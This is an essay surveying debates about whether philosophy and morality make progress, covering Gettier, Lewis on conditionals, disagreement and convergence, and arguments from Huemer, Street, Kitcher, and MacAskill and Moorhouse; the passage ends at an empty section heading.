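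Even if philosophers converge on an answer, their agreement may not be evidence that it is right. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, uses a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Smith argues that people favour evidence for what they already believe, so we lack good reason to think that philosophers do better than chance on many questions. Stoljar's best reply is that we don't have to rely on how many philosophers agree, because physicists have evidence about what matter is like and anyone can check whether Descartes's argument holds up given that evidence.

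### What philosophers knew in 2004

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher and logician at Oxford, makes a case for progress that depends less on how one separates old problems from new ones. In *Must do better* (Williamson, 2006), he argues that philosophers know more about truth and realism than they did forty years earlier because they have learned to state their ideas with much more logical precision. According to a forum discussion of the essay, *must do better* (Banno, 2025), Williamson thinks the best theories in most areas were far better developed in 2004 than in 1964, even though philosophers still disagreed about fundamentals. His examples include modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity) and the theory of truth.

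A theory of truth has to deal with sentences like "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski avoided the contradiction by not letting a language describe the truth of its own sentences. In 1975 Saul Kripke showed how a language could contain its own word for "true" if some sentences are neither true nor false. Philosophers still disagree about which approach is right, but they know much more about the drawbacks of each.

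Gary Gutting reaches a similar view in *What Philosophers Know* (2009). He examined celebrated works of recent philosophy, including some by Quine, Kripke and John Rawls, and found that their arguments were often less conclusive than their reputations suggest. He still thinks philosophers have gained a body of knowledge. They know important distinctions. They also know which versions of a general picture, such as materialism, fail and which are still worth developing, even if they don't know whether the general picture is true.

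### Gettier's counterexample

Gettier's 1963 paper against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is three pages long. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he is right only by luck, so he doesn't seem to know it.

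Gettier assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they deduce something from a justified belief, they are justified in believing that too. Together with the judgment that Smith doesn't know, these assumptions rule out the theory that justified true belief is enough for knowledge. They don't show that someone can know something without believing it, or without justification.

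One obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on any false belief. This rules out Smith's case, because he relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But suppose someone driving through an area full of fake barns happens to look at the only real one. They correctly believe that it is a barn, and they didn't infer this from anything false, yet many philosophers deny that they know it. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing such cases. If the added condition doesn't guarantee truth, a philosopher can start with a belief that meets it but is false through bad luck, then change the story so that good luck makes the belief true. If she is right, philosophers can reject at once every theory whose added condition doesn't guarantee truth.

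### Lewis's proof about conditionals

David Lewis published a result about "if" sentences in 1976 that doesn't depend on a verdict about an imaginary case. Suppose someone rolls a fair die. How confident should we be that if it lands on an even number, it lands on six? One of the three even numbers is a six, so the natural answer is 1/3. This is the conditional probability of a six given an even number. The "if" of elementary logic gives a different answer. It makes the sentence true whenever the die lands on an odd number or a six, which has a probability of 2/3. So it was tempting to think that ordinary "if" works differently, and that this equation always holds:

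P(if A, then C) = P(C | A)

Lewis assumed that the equation holds for any reasonable degrees of belief, including the ones people have after learning something new. Suppose we learn that C is true. The probability of C given A is then 1, so "if A, then C" must also have probability 1. Suppose instead we learn that C is false. Then both probabilities are 0. The probability of the sentence before we learn anything is the average of these two, weighted by how likely C is:

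P(if A, then C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)

For the die, this gives 1/6, but the equation requires 1/3. In general, the equation could hold only if P(C | A) = P(C) whenever A leaves open whether C is true. Learning that the roll was even could then never make a six more likely, which is absurd.

Lewis thereby showed that, except in trivial cases with very few possibilities, "if" can't both form statements with a fixed meaning and always satisfy the equation. Philosophers can still say that "if" sentences are neither true nor false, that their meaning changes with people's beliefs, or, as Lewis did, that the probability that such a sentence is true isn't what makes it acceptable to assert. They disagree about which option is best, but everyone who understands the proof knows that the simple view is wrong.

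### What the 2020 survey does to Gettier

Gettier's result is much more famous, but it looks less secure. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, between 21% and 25% still chose justified true belief as the analysis of knowledge. The lower figure includes in its total people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough, and the higher one is adjusted for respondents' gender and specialisation. Among those who answered, 32% preferred another analysis and 31% thought knowledge has no analysis.

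Even if everyone else rejects the theory, a 75–25 split scores only 0.25 on the simplified version of Chalmers's measure of agreement, where unanimity scores 1. Van Inwagen, who is no optimist, once suggested that all or most philosophers accept that knowledge isn't simply justified true belief. Most do seem to accept this, but not all do. The survey also can't show how much opinion has moved, because nobody asked the question in 2009.

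Stoljar can reply that the survey didn't ask whether Gettier's counterexamples work. Some respondents might choose justified true belief because they use a stricter notion of justification than Gettier did, and think Smith wasn't justified. They would then reject the theory Gettier attacked. Others may think that Smith does know, or agree with Brian Weatherson, who argued in 2003 that a simple theory can be worth keeping even if it conflicts with our intuitions about some cases. The survey doesn't separate these groups. Gettier did at least show that anyone who keeps the theory has to reject one of his assumptions or his verdict about Smith. That is progress, but it's a poor example of philosophers settling a question to everyone's satisfaction.

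### Whether these were the problems people cared about

Slezak cites Gettier for the opposite side, listing the debate Gettier started among puzzles that he says show no sign of progress after fifty years. Slezak and the optimists are partly talking about different things, since philosophers can refute a theory of knowledge without finding a better one. But people who ask what knowledge is usually want a correct answer, not only refutations of wrong ones.

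Stoljar thinks the complaint about merely negative progress is confused. If three claims can't all be true, the only way to solve the problem is to reject or change at least one of them. This is a good reply for Descartes's problem, but it doesn't help much with Gettier's, because a theory of knowledge is supposed to explain something. In such cases, Stoljar says, philosophers make progress by giving better information about what things consist of. His example is the now widely accepted idea that many conscious states consist in being aware of properties. In *Williamson on Laws and Progress in Philosophy* (2019), Stoljar argues that scientific progress also consists in better information about what depends on what.

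Many people care about other questions. The Philosophers' Magazine lists whether there is a god or an afterlife, whether we have free will, and whether moral rules are really binding. Hardly anyone has worried about whether matter is extension. Stoljar can reply that the solved problems were often connected to the ones people did worry about. The title page of the first edition of Descartes's *Meditations* promised a proof that the soul is immortal, and that proof rested mainly on his argument that mind and body are distinct. Showing that the argument fails matters to anyone who relied on it, although it doesn't settle whether there is an afterlife.

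The Philosophers' Magazine also suggests that philosophers may already have decisive arguments on some big questions, but that people resist them because the answers are unsettling. That may be true, but believers and atheists could both say it about their own arguments, so it is weak evidence of progress without an independent way to tell who is right. A better reply is that physicists haven't explained why there is a universe at all, and nobody concludes that physics has failed. But physicists have answered other questions people cared about, such as roughly how old the universe is. Optimists about philosophy need more examples like that, and Descartes's argument is one of the closest they have.

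## The case that progress does not need agreement

Chalmers and Stoljar disagree about how far philosophers have converged, but both treat convergence as a sign of how well philosophy is doing. Other philosophers think it is the wrong measure. In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue that experts can make progress on a question while they stay divided, and even while they become more divided.

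### From disagreement to no progress

They reconstruct two arguments that a pessimist might give. One is about knowledge:

1. If experts are widely divided on a question, they don't know the answer and aren't justified in believing one.
2. If they don't know the answer and aren't justified in believing one, they have made no progress on the question.

The case for the first premise is that disagreement should make people less confident. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals, each has some reason to suspect a mistake. Chalmers thinks individuals can sometimes know things that their peers reject, but Dellsén and colleagues find the premise plausible, at least where experts are split about evenly, so they attack the second premise. Suppose every earlier theory in some young field has turned out to be false. Researchers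 would have good reason to distrust their latest theory too. But if the latest theory is true, arriving at it was surely progress, whether or not anyone was justified in believing it. On this view, evidence and arguments help to bring about progress, but progress does not consist in having them. Alexander Bird would disagree, since he thinks scientific progress is the growth of knowledge.

The other argument is about convergence:

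1. If experts are widely divided on a question, they have not converged on an answer.
2. If they have not converged on an answer, they have made no progress on the question.

The first premise is almost trivial here. One reason to accept the second is that a divided group has no answer of its own, just as a department has no view on whom to hire if each member wants a different candidate. But suppose a group has an answer only when 80% of its members accept it. Then a rise in acceptance from 75% to 85% would be progress, but a rise from 65% to 75% would not, which seems arbitrary.

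This is a good objection to the view that progress requires a fixed level of agreement, but Chalmers measures how much agreement has risen, so he can count both rises.

### Progress while opinion divides

Dellsén and colleagues also describe how a field could progress without converging. One way is for its experts' answers to get closer to the truth on average. Suppose ten experts share a theory that scores 4 out of 10 for closeness to the truth, and five of them switch to a theory that scores 6. The average rises from 4 to 5, so the field has made progress, even though it has gone from unanimity to an even split. But nobody can assign the scores without already knowing a good deal about the answer. Dellsén and colleagues accept this, and say that disagreement often prevents us from telling which changes are progress.

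Dellsén and colleagues develop a different option at length in *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, which defines progress as putting people in a position to understand more. In their sense, understanding something means having an accurate and comprehensive picture of what it depends on and what depends on it. Someone who understands a car crash has a picture in which the bald tyre and the icy road contributed to it and the car's colour didn't. The person doesn't need to be justified in accepting this picture.

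Gettier's counterexamples fit this account well. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief implies that knowledge depends only on truth, belief and justification. Most philosophers who responded to Gettier kept these three conditions but gave up the claim that they are the only ones. If they are right, Gettier put his readers in a position to see that knowledge depends on something more, even though nobody has managed to say what.

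A thought experiment of Bird's shows why the phrase "in a position to" matters. A scientist, Dr N., publishes a discovery in an obscure journal. Within a few years he has died, and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Later, Professor O. finds the paper in an index and uses it in research that becomes widely known. It would be odd to say that the field lost its progress while nobody remembered the discovery. Dellsén and colleagues conclude that progress depends on what is publicly available, not on what any expert currently believes.

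It is less clear that this works for philosophy. Professor O. can presumably check Dr N.'s result, but someone who finds a forgotten defence of a moral theory will also find several attacks on it. Rule utilitarianism, for example, is roughly the theory that right acts follow whichever rules would produce the most happiness. Dellsén and colleagues say that if it were true, publishing a clear defence of it would be progress even if the defence only hardened most ethicists against it. But they concede that when experts are publicly divided, readers will naturally suspend judgment and so understand no more than before. Philosophers publish many of their disagreements, so even on this account disagreement probably slows progress in practice, although it doesn't make progress impossible.

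### Free will since 1960

Keren considers a somewhat different goal, that of understanding philosophical problems. His example is free will, where understanding has arguably grown a great deal over about sixty years, largely because philosophers recognised the importance of questions that hardly anyone had considered before 1960. One such question is whether people could give up their ordinary attitudes about responsibility, such as resentment, if they stopped believing in free will.

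Harry Frankfurt raised another such question in 1969. Philosophers had mostly assumed that people are to blame for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt asked them to imagine that Jones is deciding whether to commit a crime. Black, who wants it done, has secretly arranged to take control of Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to commit the crime for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully to blame. If so, blame depends on why someone acted, not on whether they had alternatives.

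This gave a new defence to compatibilists, who think people can have free will even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Some of their opponents responded by changing their argument, and now say that determinism would threaten free will because the ultimate causes of our acts would lie outside us, whether or not we have alternatives. Others insist that Jones did have an alternative, since he could at least have begun to decide differently. Philosophers can now separate the worry about alternatives from the worry about ultimate causes, which they used to treat as one, but they haven't settled whether free will is compatible with determinism. In 2009, 59% of those surveyed were compatibilists, 14% thought that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, and 12% thought that people have no free will.

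On Keren's account this is clearly progress, because part of understanding a problem is understanding the proposed solutions and the reasons for and against them. On Dellsén and colleagues' account, whether it is progress depends more on whether Frankfurt was right. If blame requires alternatives, he may have given many readers a less accurate picture of what blame depends on. Keren's measure is therefore easier to apply while experts disagree. Its drawback is that people could understand a debate extremely well and still all be wrong about the answer.

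### Whether agreement would be a bad sign

Some philosophers go further and doubt that we should want agreement at all. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, argues against what she calls the "pro-convergence thesis", the view that ideal philosophical progress involves significant convergence on the core questions. She imagines two large, long-lived communities of philosophers. In the convergent community, almost everyone agrees on the core questions and argues about details. They might nearly all be compatibilists, for example, and disagree only about why compatibilism is true. In the divergent community, no consensus lasts long, and some members argue that they themselves don't exist. Both communities produce plenty of books, journals and conferences.

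Helton thinks something is wrong with the convergent community, whereas the divergent one might be ideal. She doubts that we feel this only because the convergent community is unlike our own, since people don't always dislike what is unfamiliar. Many scientists, for example, longed for human flight long before anyone had built an aeroplane. She concludes that either a community that converges on the core questions is philosophically defective in some way, or our present methods are so inadequate that no use of them could ever produce philosophical knowledge.

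How bad the convergent community looks seems to depend on why its members agree. Nearly all doctors agree that germs cause disease, and nobody thinks this makes medicine worse, because the doctors were persuaded by evidence. If comparable evidence had persuaded the convergent philosophers, their agreement would be enviable. Helton allows that the real defect may be something that accompanies agreement, such as closed-mindedness, in which case agreement among open-minded philosophers would be fine.

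For readers who don't share her reaction, she also argues that it is very hard to imagine how an excellent philosophical community, however large and long-lived, could converge using anything like our current methods. That seems right, but pessimists already believe something close to it. Chalmers thinks philosophers may need new methods to settle the big questions, so he could accept that present methods won't produce convergence and still want convergence. He would only have to resist the stronger claim that present methods can't produce any philosophical knowledge.

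Smith argues more simply that agreement matters little because bias makes it a poor guide to the truth. In a 1979 experiment she cites, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed people two made-up studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that fit their own view more convincing. Other research suggests that intelligent people are just as prone to this bias. Smith regards her conclusion as good news, because philosophers can stop holding themselves to a standard they were never going to meet.

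Smith's argument does not favor every alternative standard equally. If bias makes philosophers unreliable about the truth, it should also make them unreliable about what depends on what, so they will often publish inaccurate pictures of those dependencies. The argument weakens Keren's measure less, since biased people can still find good objections to one another's views.

### Whether understanding is second best

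In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers grants that philosophers now understand the issues behind the big questions much better. But he thinks most philosophers took up the subject to find out what is true, so settling for understanding involves "something of a lowering of our sights".

Dellsén and colleagues can reply that they haven't given up on truth, since understanding requires an accurate picture. The charge fits Helen Beebee better, because she thinks philosophers only need to find coherent positions that survive examination.

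Keren thinks understanding philosophical problems is at least as valuable as knowing the answers. He imagines that scientists discover a pattern of brain activity that occurs only when someone thinks a true philosophical thought. Members of the Association of Really Good Opaque Philosophy use this pattern to find out, for example, that moral realism is true, without learning why. Members of the Association of Really Good Familiar Philosophy use ordinary arguments and understand the problems better, but are unlikely to learn the answers. Keren says most philosophers he has asked would join the familiar association, though he admits he hasn't tested this rigorously.

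Their choice shows that they want more than a list of correct answers, but it doesn't show that they want understanding more than truth. Professional philosophers also enjoy arguing, and the opaque association has little for them to do. Someone who badly wanted to know whether there is an afterlife might be keen to see the brain scans.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers what the aim of philosophy is. Of those who answered, 55.8% chose understanding and 42.2% chose truth or knowledge, with several answers allowed. So understanding is a common goal, and not just among a few optimists who want philosophy to look better. But Chalmers could say that many of these people started with a more ambitious goal and gave it up years ago. The survey can't rule this out, because Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask what respondents had wanted as students.

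### What a divided profession can know

Another reason Chalmers wants agreement is that he thinks a community seriously divided over a question doesn't collectively know the answer, even if some of its members do. He accepts that an individual can know something that peers reject, and says he would still know he was conscious however many philosophers denied it. But if a few philosophers know whether moral realism is true, outsiders can't benefit much without some way to tell who they are.

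Dellsén and colleagues argue that a group can make progress without having a collective answer. That seems right, but collective answers could still be important. Dellsén and colleagues also point out that people who keep arguing about one question have less time for others. Scientists may make more progress partly because they can agree on an answer and move on. But if everyone agreed on a badly mistaken answer, that would probably hold a field back more than most disagreements do, and critics who disagree can help to expose bias.

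### Acting without an answer

The objection is most serious for people who have to make decisions. An official who asks philosophers what to do may not be satisfied with a map of the possible views and what each one costs. But such a map can sometimes guide the decision. Suppose a health service is choosing a rule for allocating donated kidneys, and ethicists disagree about what matters most. An invented map might look like this:

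| Give the kidney to | If saving years of life matters most | If helping the sickest matters most | If a fair turn for everyone matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever would gain the most years | Best | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| The sickest patient | Unacceptable | Best | Unacceptable |
| Whoever has waited longest | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Best |
| Whoever has the most points, with points for all three | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

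The official can choose the points system without knowing which view is correct. Ethicists who disagree about what matters most could still agree on every entry, because each entry only records what follows if a certain view is true. Chalmers himself says philosophers often converge on conditional claims like these. So a divided profession may collectively know the map without knowing which view is true, which partly answers his objection about collective knowledge.

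This works only if there is an option that is acceptable on most views, and sometimes there isn't. If human embryos have the same moral status as adults, research that destroys them is killing. If they have no moral status, a ban on the research may deprive patients of treatments for no good reason. A compromise that allows some of the research still permits killing on the first view and holds back treatments on the second.

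Counting views is also risky, because a popular theory that comes in five versions would count five times, even though all five may be false. Officials could instead give more weight to the views they find more plausible, but that requires judging which views are more likely to be right. In these cases, a map can show exactly what the decision depends on, but officials still have to take a position on the question that philosophers haven't settled.

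## Whether moral views improve or only change

Most people think moral views have improved, since few would want to go back to those of 1800. Moral realists think people have been discovering moral facts. Naturalists and pragmatists think people have become better at living together, which can be progress whether or not there are independent moral facts. Sceptics accept that moral views have changed but doubt that they have moved closer to an independent truth.

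### Huemer's argument from history

Michael Huemer argues that history supports moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he claims that the world has been moving toward liberal values for centuries, and that the best explanation is that those values are correct. He uses "liberalism" broadly, to mean the view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong.

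Huemer points to changes on many issues at once. In Europe the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were when he wrote. Attitudes changed along with behaviour. People once called Alexander and Peter "the Great" largely because they conquered their neighbours, and in 1804 the sitting American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks.

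The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Over centuries, societies around the world have moved toward liberal values on many different issues.
2. Genetic change can't explain this. It is too slow, and there is no reason to think that racists started having fewer children in the 1960s.
3. Saying that culture changed only restates what needs explaining, and a separate local cause for each issue would require a huge coincidence.
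4. If liberal values are correct and people have some ability to recognise this, a movement toward them is what we should expect.
5. So the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually been finding this out.

Huemer's account of moral progress only requires a few people in each generation to be slightly less biased than the rest. He doesn't think most people have much moral insight. These reformers rarely get far from the norms they grew up with. In 1689, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once his readers accepted that, a later generation could see that atheists deserved toleration too.

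Huemer argues that injustice can explain events even though moral facts have no physical effects, because an explanation can work by showing that an outcome was likely. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to recognise its injustice eventually and abolish it. He adds that people know arithmetic even though numbers don't cause anything either.

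Huemer's argument is weakest where it assumes that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. He supports this by arguing that reformers are usually more rational than their opponents and often have influential jobs, such as writer or professor. But when he criticises a rival theory, he points out that rich and secure aristocrats were typically the ones oppressing everyone else. Writers and professors also promoted eugenics and fascism, so influence can help bad moral ideas spread as well as good ones.

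### Parfit's hopes for ethics

Derek Parfit, another realist, was hopeful about ethics because its non-religious study was young. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that religious belief had long prevented people from reasoning freely about morality. Very few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work, and many people had begun to study it systematically only around 1960. He concluded that nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics, so it wasn't irrational to have high hopes.

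This is a good reply to anyone who thinks two thousand years of failure show that ethics is hopeless, but it is weaker as a prediction. By Parfit's dating, systematic secular ethics is now nearly three times as old as when he wrote, and all the main theories still have able defenders.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit tried to show that the main moral theories were closer than they looked, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally choose as universal laws. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Consequentialists ask what would make things go best. Parfit argued that everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best, and that nobody's other reasons are decisive against them. If so, these are the principles everyone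 could rationally choose. He argued that nobody could reasonably reject them either, and concluded that revised versions of the three theories support the same principles.

Parfit's combined theory leaves out the many consequentialists who judge each act by its own results. They may have to say that a surgeon should secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, if nobody will ever find out. The best rules forbid this, because people would be afraid to go to hospital if everyone accepted a rule that allowed it, and Kantians and contractualists can agree. In a commentary published with the book, Susan Wolf also doubted that the traditions fit into a single system, since each may capture something that the others miss. Parfit probably showed that Kantians can accept much more of consequentialism than people had thought, but that is a long way from agreement among moral philosophers.

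Parfit also thought that nearly everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepted that realism would be hard to defend if this were false. The claim is hard to test because nobody has been in those conditions.

### Progress without independent moral facts

Philip Kitcher treats morality as a social technology, and his account of how it developed doesn't depend on independent moral facts. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he starts with early humans living in small groups. They cared about one another, but not reliably, and when someone ignored another's interests, the group had to spend a lot of time making peace. Rules allowed people to restrain themselves in advance. Different groups tried different rules, and some dealt with these failures of concern better than others.

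Kitcher counts solving such problems as progress and defines moral truth in terms of progress. Roughly, a moral claim counts as true if people would adopt the matching rule as they made progress and keep it through further progress. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he adds that past advances depended too much on chance, and that people could make progress more deliberately. They would look for complaints that society has ignored, bring the people affected into the discussion, get the facts right, and search for a solution everyone could live with.

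A defender of hierarchy could object that slavery also solves the problem of conflict if the slaves are too frightened to rebel. Kitcher can reply that the underlying problem is unmet interests, not open conflict, and that slavery leaves the slaves' interests unmet. That seems right, but it assumes the slaves' interests should count. If a slaveholder denies this, facts about how morality began won't prove him wrong. Kitcher can show that abolition was progress by a standard most people share, but he can't show that everyone has to share that standard.

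In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus on one kind of improvement, the extension of moral concern to foreigners, other races and animals. This is hard to explain if, as many evolutionary theorists think, humans evolved to help their own group and distrust everyone else. Buchanan and Powell answer that human moral psychology is flexible. Distrust helped our ancestors survive when strangers were likely to bring disease or violence, but openness could benefit them when strangers were harmless and useful to trade with. Medicine, effective government and markets have since removed many of the old threats, which allows people to reason their way to wider concern. But a leader can revive the distrust by describing a minority as vermin or invaders.

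Huemer rejects hypotheses like this. He says it is unclear why evolution would have made people liberal when they are secure, and he points again to the aristocrats, who were secure but not liberal. Buchanan and Powell have a decent answer to the first point, because the danger from strangers did vary from place to place. The aristocrats are a better objection, though medieval nobles also died of plague and fought one another, so they may have been less secure than they look. It seems most likely that security makes wider concern easier without guaranteeing it, since plenty of people in rich, safe countries are still indifferent to animals.

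Realists don't have to reject either account. Fear may distort moral judgment as it distorts other judgments, in which case safer people may see the moral facts more clearly. But Buchanan and Powell's explanation works just as well if there are no such facts, which makes it harder for Huemer to claim that his is the best.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution is a problem for realism itself. She gives a debunking argument, which is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. She starts from values that people hold almost everywhere, such as caring for one's children and returning favours, which are just what natural selection would favour. She suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel they ought to kill children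 who weren't their own, and women might not hold it against them.

Her argument can be put in five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists have to say either that this influence was unrelated to the moral facts or that it was related to them.
3. If it was unrelated, it would take an incredible coincidence for most of our values to be right, so they are probably wrong.
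4. If it was related, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral facts. But there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not there was any moral fact about it.
5. So realists can't explain why our values would match the moral facts.

Street compares the influence of selection in step 3 to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Someone might object that reason can serve as a compass, since people can reflect on their evolved values and reject the bad ones. Street replies that people can test their values only against other values they hold, so if evolution contaminated all the values they started with, it also contaminated the tools they use to correct them.

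Street thinks things can still be good or bad, but that their value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. On her view, broken bones are bad for us because we evolved to mind them, and because we still mind them after examining that attitude in light of our others. It would then be no coincidence that our evolved attitudes fit what is good or bad for us.

Several realists have replied. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had, and that they can accept what follows whether or not pain is usually bad. If it is, evolution led people to a true belief about pain, even if it did so for unrelated reasons. If it isn't, people are wrong about something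 very basic, and realists should accept that their moral beliefs are unreliable.

Skarsaune's reply shows that realists may be right, but it gives them no way to tell which case they are in without relying on the belief in question. The main question is probably whether they may do that. People can't defend eyesight without relying on their senses either, but eyesight leads to predictions that succeed or fail. Huemer himself says it seems illegitimate to use a culture's values to show that the culture judges values well.

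Huemer accepts half of the evolutionary argument. He agrees that evolution explains why people favour their own group and admire successful violence, and so casts doubt on the illiberal values of the past. But he argues that it doesn't predict equal concern for strangers, which looks more like the result of overcoming a bias. Street's side can answer that people may start from an evolved concern for their own group, notice that outsiders are similar, and extend the concern to them for the sake of consistency. In that case, liberal values also rest on evolved ones. To avoid this conclusion, Huemer needs people to see moral truths through an ability that evolution didn't thoroughly corrupt. He thinks they know mathematics through the same ability, but philosophers also disagree about how mathematical knowledge works.

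### Judging the past by present standards

Another sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that people in any age will judge the past by their own values and so will always find progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this point in *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They illustrate it with an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and each could think they were lucky to be standing in exactly the right place.

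An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a society has answered 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and every century it picks 10 of them at random and decides each one again by tossing a coin. About half of those 10 answers will change. People today will then agree with about 95% of the answers from one century ago, 90% from two centuries ago and 67% from ten centuries ago. They will see a thousand years of movement toward their own views, although nothing has improved.

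So the fact that older views look worse to us is not evidence of progress. But coin tosses don't explain the trends Huemer describes, in which views on related questions keep moving in the same direction and different societies converge. Some criticisms of the past also use the past's own standards. American slaveholders who declared that all men are created equal contradicted themselves, and their contemporaries could point that out.

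The charge is also a reason to look for changes for the worse, since people may overlook them. Huemer says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to mass incarceration and factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900 and by 2025 was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. They add that if it is good to add happy people to the world, as some views hold, the shift to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. These are mostly changes in what people do, so they don't refute Huemer's claim about attitudes, but they make the overall record look much more mixed.

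### Whether convergence requires moral facts

If moral views have converged, the explanation doesn't have to be moral facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three other possibilities. The spread of liberal values may be largely an accident of who gained power. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian. Industrial economies may also favour liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies get richer. Or trade and the risk of war may give countries an incentive to conform.

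Pressure can change what people sincerely believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War.

Huemer would say that these explanations are too piecemeal. Perhaps slavery became unprofitable in industrial economies, but it would be strange if women's suffrage happened to become useful, and torture less useful, at the same time. This isn't a serious problem for the explanations, because the changes weren't independent. Campaigners against one kind of exclusion borrowed arguments from campaigners against another, and once people had accepted equal rights as an argument in one case, others could ask why it didn't apply to them. Countries also copied one another, and many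 went through industrialisation and the same world wars.

A realist can reply that power also helped to spread modern medicine, and nobody thinks this counts against the germ theory of disease. But doctors anywhere can check whether antibiotics work. The best evidence for realism would be societies that reached liberal values without much contact with one another. There seem to be few clear cases of this from the last two centuries, when most of the change took place.

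It is also unclear how far views are still converging. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over forty years on matters such as divorce, homosexuality and abortion. In Africa and Asia, acceptance of these was flat or falling. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that they haven't vetted the study and that such changes are hard to measure. Moral facts could explain the liberal trend, but ordinary causes seem able to explain most of it, so the trend isn't strong evidence for moral realism.

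### Whether people would converge in the future

MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people with power are unlikely to come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They think this holds even if nothing such as extinction gets in the way, and even with help from AI systems far more intelligent than people.

Optimists can point out that nearly everyone already wants health, wealth and freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what to use them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first may aim for a state of continuous bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second may see little value in it.

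People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may move far apart with more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting. A hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that reflection is at least partly random, so it illustrates the pessimistic view more than it supports it. If good arguments pull people toward the same conclusion, as Parfit hoped, more reflection could bring their views closer together.

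AI advisers could correct many factual and logical mistakes, and a lot of moral disagreement may depend on such mistakes. But people might not want advice that challenges their basic values. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since there is only so much they can usefully spend on themselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

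Their main argument covers both realism and anti-realism. If realism is true, people might converge on the correct view, but it would probably strike them as very strange. They might accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning about it for fear of feeling obliged to act. If anti-realism is true, people may be happier to act on their conclusions, but nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same conclusions. Even two people who think only happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

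This conclusion depends heavily on an assumption from an earlier essay in the same series, that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value they could. If that's right, small moral disagreements can make the future much worse. If many futures would be about equally good, rough agreement might be enough. The assumption is a disputed claim about value, and people who mainly want everyone to live decent lives will probably reject it.

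MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people who disagree. One group could fill the Milky Way with the kind of society most people would like, while another used the remaining galaxies to create as much happiness as possible. Each might get nearly everything it wanted without agreeing with the other. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his guess at how much of its potential value the future will achieve, if we survive, from under 1% to between 5% and 10%.

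### What it would mean to speed moral inquiry up

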